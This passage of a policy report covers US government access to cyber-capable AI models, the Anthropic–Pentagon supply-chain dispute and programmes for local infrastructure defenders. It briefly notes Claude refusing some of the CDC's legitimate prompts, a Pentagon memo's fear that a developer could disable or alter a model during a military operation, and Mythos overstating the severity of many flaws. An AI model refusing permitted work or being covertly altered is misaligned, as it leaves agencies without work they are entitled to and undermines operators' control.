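- Officials from several agencies run the review, in high-security environments that log access in detail.
- Employees have only limited access to the model during the review.

Nolan takes the last point to mean the developer's own staff, which would stop a company from freely using its new model while the government examines it. It could also refer to government employees, since the order requires protection against government insiders. The reported definition also seems inconsistent with the order, which covers models based on their measured cyber capability and doesn't exclude those that anyone can download. Either the framework adds conditions to the classified threshold or the sources have described it loosely.

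Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that even companies at the briefing left without knowing how to approach the government, how long a review would take or who would have access to their models.

Smaller developers had less information because officials had mostly left them out of the conversations, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A company that has not seen the rules can hardly judge whether to volunteer, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that such firms would stay out for that reason. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also do not know whether they may submit a model, and they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

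Nolan also notes that exclusion has an advantage for the excluded developers, who can release a model without a review. The framework is too new for anyone to know whether buyers will value approval enough to outweigh that advantage. Excluding downloadable models is awkward for the government because they trail the best closed models by only months. Some of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which would have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme even if it covered them.

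In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain, in an unclassified reply within 30 days, what standards it used to restrict models. The letter allowed for a classified annex, so the senators were not asking for the secret tests to become public. On 9 September, a coalition of 28 organisations from left and right made a similar request to Trump in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The White House framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covers or who has seen it.

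### Astra and the 30-day timetable

The clearest use of the framework so far is the administration's review of GPT-6 Astra before its release, which Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He called the review productive and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

The table compares the order's steps with what OpenAI and the government are known to have done. The release dates come from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

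| Step in the order | Astra |
|---|---|
| The developer asks whether the model is covered | By 7 August, OpenAI had told the administration that it would delay the release over Astra's cyber capabilities. Neither side has said whether the NSA director designated the model. |
| The government gets access for up to 30 days | Counting back from the first release, access could have begun on 4 August at the earliest. The actual date is not public. |
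| Trusted partners get the model | On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. |
| General release | OpenAI promised access for paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days". |

Officials briefed companies on the framework on 4 August, so if OpenAI used the full 30 days, the review began almost as soon as the rules existed.

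The dates fit the order, but they would also fit an ordinary evaluation under OpenAI's agreement with CAISI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a "standard testing process together with the government" and said that officials had asked for no changes, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the model's system card. OpenAI's own safety rules, not the review, caused the delay in August, because they required stronger safeguards before the company could release a model that might be in its "Critical" grade.

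The order's effect on the partner stage is also unclear. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work first, then extend that use to Daybreak Blue. This resembles the order's early access for trusted partners, but OpenAI was already releasing models to vetted security teams in stages before Trump signed the order. It is not publicly known whether the government helped choose Astra's first users, as it had with Sol's.

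## How federal agencies gained, lost and regained access

A pre-release review gives a few officials an early look at a model, but an agency that wants to use the model in its daily work has to get access another way. The public record of how agencies do this is fullest for Anthropic's Mythos models. Less than six weeks before Anthropic announced the first of them, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

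### The dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War began over the terms of use for Anthropic's Claude models, not over cybersecurity. The fullest account is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban and could not see how the department used the model.

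In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. According to Lin's summary in the court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

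On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers security, which bars it from some or all government contracts. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, and the second that the military could not do without it. These positions are hard to reconcile, and Lin later counted the inconsistency against the government.

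Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump issued his order, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Agencies complied within days, including some with no obvious use for autonomous weapons. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services cut off access to Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, ordered Anthropic's tools blocked for all its users.

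The department gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He added that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes extensively from a later appeals court opinion. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract wording.

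Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In late March, Judge Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government-wide ban. On 8 April, one day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. As MeriTalk explained, the two decisions left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude, but not in their work for the Pentagon.

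### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos Preview. The NSA, part of the department that had just called Anthropic a security risk, got the model in the first round. CAISI was reportedly also testing the model in April, as was NASA, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. CISA, the main civilian cyber-defence agency, had been briefed but did not have access, according to Axios.

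The government offered Lin no evidence to explain why it would work on Mythos with a company it considered an intolerable risk. One possible legal explanation for the NSA's access is that the designation concerned procurement, and Anthropic was providing some of its help to national security customers for free. Another is that the department had given itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. But neither fits well with the fear that Anthropic might sabotage its own model.

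CISA's absence is harder to explain. Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed it. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million, and the administration had shifted influence over policy to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Homeland Security's block on Anthropic's tools may also have discouraged CISA from asking for access, although Lin had suspended the underlying ban by the time Mythos appeared.

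In mid-April, other agencies had reason to think that they would soon get the model. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at OMB, wrote in an email about Mythos that the administration was working with developers and intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", and that more information should follow in the coming weeks. Bloomberg reported that the White House was working to give agencies access. The next day an OMB spokesperson denied this in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* and added that OMB had no policy process on access. Strictly read, the email and the denial are compatible, because Barbaccia had not promised access. But an agency's technology chief who read both could not have known whether to prepare for the model.

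On the day of the denial, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that the next steps would concern how departments other than the Pentagon could use Mythos. Cairncross and the Treasury were negotiating for civilian access.

Meanwhile, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Some officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. If so, each new customer could have left less capacity for the agencies already using the model.

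By early June, agency technology chiefs were expressing their annoyance anonymously. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* cites five people familiar with the matter. One said ONCD had imposed a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic, while private companies were already using the model. Another said nobody had briefed them. Anthropic had ended up holding its own briefings for agency technology chiefs in early May.

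A more cautious source in the same report said that ONCD had in some cases lobbied for wider access and that the frustration varied from agency to agency. Rather than wait for Mythos, some technology chiefs were asking software companies to tell them about flaws sooner and trying to automate more of their patching, which would help against attackers whichever model an agency had.

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June, about two months after the NSA. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 11 June that officials had considered having CISA use the model to scan other agencies' networks, which would have given those agencies some of the benefit without needing their own accounts. ONCD had still not set clear rules for using the model several days later, when Defense One published *CISA now has full Mythos Preview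 access, people familiar say*.

### The tests on classified systems

On 11 June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that when the government used Mythos, the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. He said he heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

Other officials gave a milder account. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that one told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was an authorised red-team test. On 23 June an official told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems (Winnipeg Free Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA declined to comment.

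To break in, an attacker who has found a vulnerability still needs a working exploit and a way to reach the classified network. A red team may start with access to the network, as AISI's testers did in their simulated company. Nobody has published how many systems the NSA's testers examined, what access they began with, how serious the flaws were or whether anyone exploited them.

The public evidence supports only the narrower claim that authorised testers used Mythos to find flaws in classified systems. Warner's version could still be closer to the truth than the officials', because he had spoken to Rudd directly and they have an interest in making their systems sound safer.

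### The June export directive

On 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, the government directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a more restricted counterpart to Mythos 5, to the public earlier that month. Officials acted after discovering weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic did not think the problem warranted the directive, and more than 100 security experts and executives signed a letter asking the government to reverse it.

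The export control directive applied based on users' nationality, even inside the United States. A French engineer at an American bank in New York would have counted as a foreign national. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans and customers in allied countries. Checking the nationality of everyone using a public model would have been very hard, which is probably why the company did not try to block only foreign nationals.

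The directive was aimed at foreign users and did not itself bar NSA staff, who are all American citizens, but parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 anyway. One of Defense One's two sources said some analysts had received notice that their access would end, while the other said the NSA might still have earlier versions under older agreements. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said the red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The directive thus interrupted the agency's security work, and staff could not be sure which models they still had.

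The directive did not cover Mythos Preview, the older model, which CISA had received only days earlier. This apparently left CISA in a better position than the NSA teams that had moved on to the new model.

The government lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cybersecurity firms, according to the Deccan Chronicle report. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by 1 July the Commerce Department had allowed both models to return to their respective users. The interruption had lasted a little under three weeks. It is unclear whether all of the NSA's affected teams got Mythos 5 back.

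Within days, unnamed sources said that CISA was using Mythos to look for bugs in government code, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*. iTnews' *US cyber agency using Mythos to audit government code* describes the work as scanning repositories, where programmers keep source code. This is more cautious than the scans of agency networks that the White House had discussed in June. Scanning a copy of the code cannot knock a live system offline, but it also cannot show whether the finished system is badly configured. CISA has not published which agencies' code it scanned or how many flaws it found.

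### Two laws, two rulings

The supply-chain dispute outlasted the export directive by months. On 27 August Lin struck down the first designation in her final ruling on it. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand, and had applied the law too broadly. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop doing business with Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

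By then the government had backed away from Michael's main technical argument. Neither side disputed that once Anthropic had delivered a model to the department's systems, the company could not access it, change it or shut it down. Cloud providers and the department also tested each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin thought this claim rested mainly on the company's public criticism. She stressed that the department was free to buy its AI from someone else.

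On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Part of the difference comes from the wording of the laws.

| | Section 3252, enacted in 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion of a national security system | Manipulating a product so as to deny its function; the majority held that the motive does not matter |
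| Ruling | Unlawful (San Francisco, 27 August) | Lawful (Washington, 25 September) |
| Position in November | Set aside | In force, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing before the court |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law concerned what the company did, not why. He answered the point about delivered models by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". This argument is especially serious for cyber-capable models. They improve so quickly that an agency using last year's version could be far behind an attacker, so an agency that adopts one is also relying on the developer's next model.

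But the same is true of every developer. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had also focused on Claude's unpredictability, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity cannot justify singling out Anthropic when the government accepts that competitors' models are equally opaque.

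The contract dispute does distinguish Anthropic. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), writing from outside the government, argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan properly if a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. He is right that this creates uncertainty, and it would be a good reason for the department to choose another supplier. It is a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in the department's systems for tasks that neither red line covers, such as checking code. The majority answered that examining each contractor's uses would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty, so Hegseth could make "a clean break".

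The courts disagreed over free speech for reasons that statutory wording does not explain. Lin concluded from Trump's and Hegseth's public statements that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The appeals court found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Both motives may have been present, since Hegseth complained about the restrictions and accused the company of "arrogance" in the same announcement.

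For now, civilian agencies may use Anthropic's models, while the Department of War can bar them from its systems and from its contractors' work on those systems. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) confirmed that Lin's ruling was still in effect after the September decision, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had reported that the government was expected to appeal it. The department's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products passed in early September. It is not publicly known whether the department made an exception for the NSA's use of Mythos.

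On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and even after a rehearing the court could side with the department.

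### Lessons for agencies

Every interruption to Mythos and Claude described here began with a government decision, although Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might cut off the government. An agency could have negotiated excellent terms with Anthropic and still lost the model because of a presidential post or a directive about foreigners.

Contract terms can also prevent more ordinary problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the general commercial version instead of one adapted for government. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, but a contract that named the right version could have prevented it. A cyber team that needs a permissive model could likewise avoid such refusals by naming that model in its contract.

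A workable contract would also say in advance which exceptions to its restrictions exist and which official may invoke them. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its red lines. Michael later presented this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. A commander would understandably dislike having to call a supplier during an operation, even if the supplier meant the offer as a concession.

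Having a second supplier only partly protects an agency from losing access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched early Mythos Preview on one of AISI's main tests, so an agency that lost Mythos had an alternative. But from 26 June until the controls on Anthropic's models ended, restrictions that the government had imposed or requested applied to both companies' newest models. An agency also has to pass the second company's vetting and learn how its model behaves, which it can hardly do during an emergency.

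The more dependable backup may be an older model that the agency already has permission to use, as CISA had in June. An agency is also safer from a sudden loss of access if it hosts its own copy of a model, though the developer can then supervise its use less closely. Anthropic could disable Mythos 5 for its customers, but it could not shut down a copy of Claude on the department's own systems.

The complaints about ONCD suggest an easier improvement, which is to tell agencies how they may use the models they have. CISA had a powerful model but no clear instructions for it. Before anyone starts scanning, some office has to decide which systems the model may examine, who may see the results and who is responsible if a scan breaks something. Those decisions don't require new technology or a final choice of supplier. In early June Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI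 by the military and intelligence agencies, but parts of the intelligence community already had Mythos, and the technology chiefs who complained were responsible for agency networks across the government.

Skilled staff are harder to supply than instructions. They have to check whether each reported flaw is real and decide what to do about it, which is why one of Defense One's sources said access was no "magical silver bullet". CISA was taking on this work after losing a third of its staff, and several senior officials at ONCD, including its head of policy, had made plans to leave by early June.

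Many agencies were already behind on work that needed no advanced AI. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that over 75 percent of federal civilian agencies had missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). CISA had issued the requirement as a "binding" directive, but the inspector general said CISA has no power to make agencies comply.

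## How access reaches local governments and infrastructure operators

A federal agency that gets a cyber-capable model usually has some security staff to run it, but many water utilities, rural hospitals and counties have none. These organizations are also outside the federal government, so no single office can order them to use a model or decide how they use it.

By August 2026, local governments and infrastructure operators had an urgent reason to want help. *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* (Starks, 2026) reports that attackers had hit 30 water systems in 12 states, in what Texas Governor Greg Abbott called "an Iranian-backed cyberattack". *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (Texas Cyber Command, 2026) describes attacks in several states on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and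 valves. These controllers were reachable from the internet, and the obvious first fix is to disconnect them from it. That requires someone who knows the plant, but it doesn't require an AI model.

### Why an account is not enough

Rural water utilities usually have no security experts on staff (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). Hospitals are often only a little better off. Rural Health Information Hub's *Cybersecurity for Rural Healthcare Facilities* summarises reports of small teams working at capacity, trouble offering competitive pay, and extra work for the remaining staff when someone leaves.

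These organisations' typical security budgets are hard to estimate, but software licences are a small part of the problem. OpenAI normally charges governments $15 per user per month, so accounts for five people would cost $900 a year, far less than a security engineer's salary. Additional usage charges can be much larger than the licence fee, because a long search for flaws may use many millions of tokens.

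Even if a utility had an account and the model reported that a chlorine pump's controller accepts commands without a password, someone would still have to find out whether an outsider could reach that controller and what the pump would do if it restarted. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* similarly says that many operators need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems.

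The utility also did not write the controller's software, so it probably has no source code to give the model, and only the manufacturer can issue a proper patch. If the flaw is in a billing service that another company hosts, the utility may need that company's permission even to look for it. Once a patch exists, installing it may mean stopping a pump the town needs.

### Three routes

An operator can run a model itself, have someone else run it, or get subsidised access along with training.

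| Route | Who runs the model | Who sees the results | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The operator's own staff | The operator; the developer may also read requests that its filters flag | Under OpenAI's August terms, the operator pays third-party claims arising from misuse of its access, unless it is a public body that cannot legally promise this |
| An intermediary | A security company, sector body or government programme | The intermediary first, then the operator | Depends on the contract between them |
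| Subsidised access with training | The operator's staff, with outside help | The operator and any helpers it lets in | Probably the same as for direct access, unless the helpers accept some of the risk |

Direct access suits a county or large utility that already has a security team. An intermediary makes more sense for those without one. Hundreds of utilities may use the same type of controller, and an intermediary with a skilled team can test it once and tell all of them about any flaw, so each utility doesn't have to find it alone. The disadvantage is that the intermediary then holds a list of many utilities' weaknesses, which would be valuable to an attacker.

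Some intermediaries are companies that monitor many customers' networks. OpenAI works with a group of these companies called the Daybreak Defense Network, whose members offer more than 35 products and services that use OpenAI's cyber models. OpenAI promises these partners' customers "clear safeguards, and accountable delivery", but this promise does not settle who pays if a scan breaks something.

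Sector bodies can do the same job. The National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a hacker collective, set up the Water Watch Center in August. It pays security firms to advise rural water utilities and monitor them for intrusions, and by late November it was offering this help free in 26 states. The centre does not provide access to a model, but it has solved the problem of getting skilled people to utilities that have none, which any model programme will also face.

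A state or county could also be the intermediary for its towns, but it might need special terms, because OpenAI and Anthropic both limit what a customer may do for other organisations.

The main example of the third route is a pilot that OpenAI announced in September with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). MS-ISAC shares threat intelligence with thousands of public organisations, including utilities, public hospitals and schools, and helps them respond to attacks. The pilot gives an initial group of government and water-system defenders access to OpenAI's cyber models, guided training and hands-on help. The trainers are meant to help them check which findings are real, decide which matter most and coordinate repairs. These are the right tasks for a small team, but a utility with no security staff would first have to find someone to take part.

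### Section 2(c) of the executive order

Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of unreleased models, also covers help for defenders. In section 2(c), Trump gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, 30 days to release binding directives and other guidance "as appropriate". These had three purposes:

- to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems;
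- to establish or expand federal programmes and services that enhance AI-enabled defensive tools;
- to "facilitate access" to security tools and services, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure.

The third purpose matters most to small operators, and the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. But "facilitate" does not require CISA to supply a model, and "where appropriate" lets it decide that a given operator should not have one. CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so it has to rely on guidance, services and persuasion to reach a county.

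CISA acted quickly on the federal part. Shortly after the signing, its acting director, Nick Andersen, promised that it would start giving its federal partners access to an AI platform "before the end of the week", according to Cybersecurity Dive. He said directives on managing vulnerabilities would follow soon. On 10 June CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off fixing less dangerous ones.

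A county may copy that approach, but the directive does not help it get a model. CISA does not appear to have published separate guidance on how local operators can obtain covered models. It has also lost staff, including experts in AI security, which leaves fewer people to do such work. Conduit Street's *Federal Executive Order Expands Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), an article for Maryland's counties, said just after the order was signed that it could "eventually" benefit county governments. Six months later, that benefit still seems to be in the future.

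The order provides no new money for any of this. Section 2(e) told the Office of Management and Budget to look for funds in existing grant programmes for applicants who are "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection", which fits a toolmaker better than a town that wants to use the tool. A general clause makes the whole order subject to whatever money Congress provides.

### Free help from companies

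The White House has instead asked companies to donate their services. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had been planning state pilots since it published a national cybersecurity strategy earlier in the year. It launched the first, Project Watershed 250, in Texas on 31 August. For six months, companies will assess water utilities' defences, run test attacks on them, and help fix the weaknesses they find. ONCD and Texas Cyber Command, the state's cybersecurity agency, oversee the work.

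*Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and the industrial-security firm Dragos, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials promised AI tools for the utilities' defenders. Microsoft and Google can both use Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, but it is not publicly known whether anyone is using a cyber-capable model in the Texas water pilot.

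Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems. If each of the 13 companies helped ten of them, the pilot would reach fewer than 2 percent. It is therefore too small to protect the state's water supply by itself, though it can show which kinds of help work. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the government would "find out what works" and then expand the pilot.

A second pilot, Project Lifeline 250, began in South Carolina on 26 October, this time for rural hospitals instead of water utilities. One participant is Newberry Hospital (Greenville Business Magazine, 2026, *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program*). The plans include equipment, which better access to a model could not provide. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) lists backup devices that would keep critical care going after an attack and replacements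 for risky old equipment.

ONCD has not said what happens to the hospitals and utilities after the six months end. A company that has been monitoring a hospital's network for free could leave or start charging. Starks also points out that ONCD has so far announced partnerships only with Republican-led states.

Both pilots depend on operators signing up. The Biden administration had tried to require security audits of water systems, but the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew the rule after several Republican-led states challenged it in court. Voluntary offers can have low uptake. Microsoft and Google began giving rural hospitals free security help in 2024, and about three months later, roughly 350 of 1,800 small and rural hospitals had used it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Few rural hospitals are using free cybersecurity help, White House says*.

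Take-up improved with time. Healthcare Facilities Today's *More Than 700 Rural Hospitals Join Microsoft Cybersecurity Initiative* reports participation in Microsoft's programme about 18 months after it started. That is around 40 percent of the same 1,800 hospitals, so more than half had probably still not joined, even though the programme was free and most hospitals already use Microsoft's software.

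### OpenAI's billion-dollar offer

OpenAI made a much larger offer on 3 September, when it announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders and committed $1 billion to it. OpenAI said in one place that the money would cover training, technical support, partnerships and subsidised access to its cyber models, and in another that the full $1 billion was for subsidised access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit towards OpenAI's own products. A utility could use the credit to have a model review old code or test a fix, but not to hire an engineer or buy a new controller. The $1 billion figure also depends on OpenAI's own prices, so the offer may cost the company much less to provide.

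In the United States, OpenAI gives priority to operators of essential services such as water systems and the electric grid, along with state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, maintainers of open-source software and other organisations with few security resources. Applicants use a form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, to describe what they protect and how the credits would help. OpenAI warns them that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model, and asks them not to include details of any vulnerabilities. OpenAI separately promises to approve every verified American public body for Daybreak Blue, the lower access tier, so a verified county can get an account but may not get funding to use it.

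OpenAI wants recipients to use up the credit within six months, by early March 2027. Even if the credit were split evenly among 10,000 organisations, five times as many as OpenAI had approved for Daybreak when it made the offer, each would get $100,000. A utility with no security staff would struggle to use that much in six months. Larger organisations, or security companies that work for many small ones, are more likely to manage it. If the credits run out in March, utilities that have come to depend on the models will have to pay for access themselves.

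Since September, OpenAI has announced several further offers:

- On 10 September it agreed with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, to drop its licence fee and halve its usage charges. OpenAI extended the same terms to state, local and tribal governments.
- On 23 September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine to help it defend civilian infrastructure.
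- On 4 December it announced a statewide agreement with California on similar terms, with no minimum number of users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026) describes a deal for ChatGPT Enterprise, meant for work such as managing budgets and reviewing documents, not for finding software flaws.
- Three days earlier, it had announced that GPT-6 Cyber models were coming to Amazon's Bedrock service, where it had previously listed only older Daybreak models. Newsroom America reports that the deal includes up to $25 million in credits and a joint programme that provides engineers to customers.

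These offers and contracts do not show how much help has arrived. Halfway through the six months, OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the $1 billion organisations have used, how many small utilities have received any, or how many flaws they have fixed. It said in September that its second meeting for utilities drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, who together serve more than half of the US population. A group serving that many people must include some very large utilities, so the figure is little evidence about small ones.

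No other AI developer appears to have promised small operators a comparable sum. Microsoft's programme for rural hospitals has a better record of use, but it provides security assessments, staff training, technical support and discounts, and is not known to include a cyber-capable model.

### What operators have achieved so far

No American state, city or utility appears to have published measured results from using a cyber-capable model on its own systems. The closest thing is OpenAI's account of its support after the attacks on water systems. It offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI reports that, without interrupting water service, teams used this support to review code and system settings, check whether reported flaws were real, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked.

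If that is accurate, it partly answers the objection that a utility cannot repair anything without shutting down. But OpenAI did not name any utility, say how many flaws were found or fixed, or explain whose code the teams patched. The code's owner matters because a utility can correct its own settings and scripts in an afternoon, but the manufacturer would have to fix a flaw inside a commercial controller. It is also unclear how much of the work the utilities' staff did themselves and how much they relied on OpenAI's engineers, who cannot visit every small water system in the country.

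The Texas pilot ends around the start of March and could provide better evidence if Texas Cyber Command publishes how many utilities took part, what the testers found and how much of it the utilities had fixed.

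## From finding flaws to fixing them

A flaw is just as dangerous after a model finds it as before. Somebody still has to confirm it, report it, write a patch and install the patch, and different people usually do each of these jobs:

1. Whoever runs the model gets a list of suspected flaws. This can be a developer such as Anthropic, an agency such as CISA, or a company searching its own code.
2. Security engineers reproduce each suspected flaw to see whether it is real. They also judge how severe it is and check whether a fix already exists.
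3. The engineers send a confidential report to the software's maintainers. For a commercial product, these are the manufacturer's staff. For open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, they are often volunteers.
4. The maintainers write, test and release a patch.
5. Every organisation that uses the software installs the patch on its own machines.

By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovering it. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder waits about 45 days from its release so that users have time to install it.

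### What happened to the flaws Anthropic found

The fullest public record of these steps comes from Anthropic, which spent several months using Claude Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. On 22 May 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had listed 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked only 1,752 of those 6,202, or 28 percent.

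They confirmed that 1,587 of the 1,752 flaws were real (91 percent), but agreed that only 1,094 (62 percent) were high or critical in severity. Mythos Preview had therefore exaggerated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws. One of the correctly rated flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers.

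Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would turn out to be high or critical. The projection holds only if the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, and it is too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing cases.

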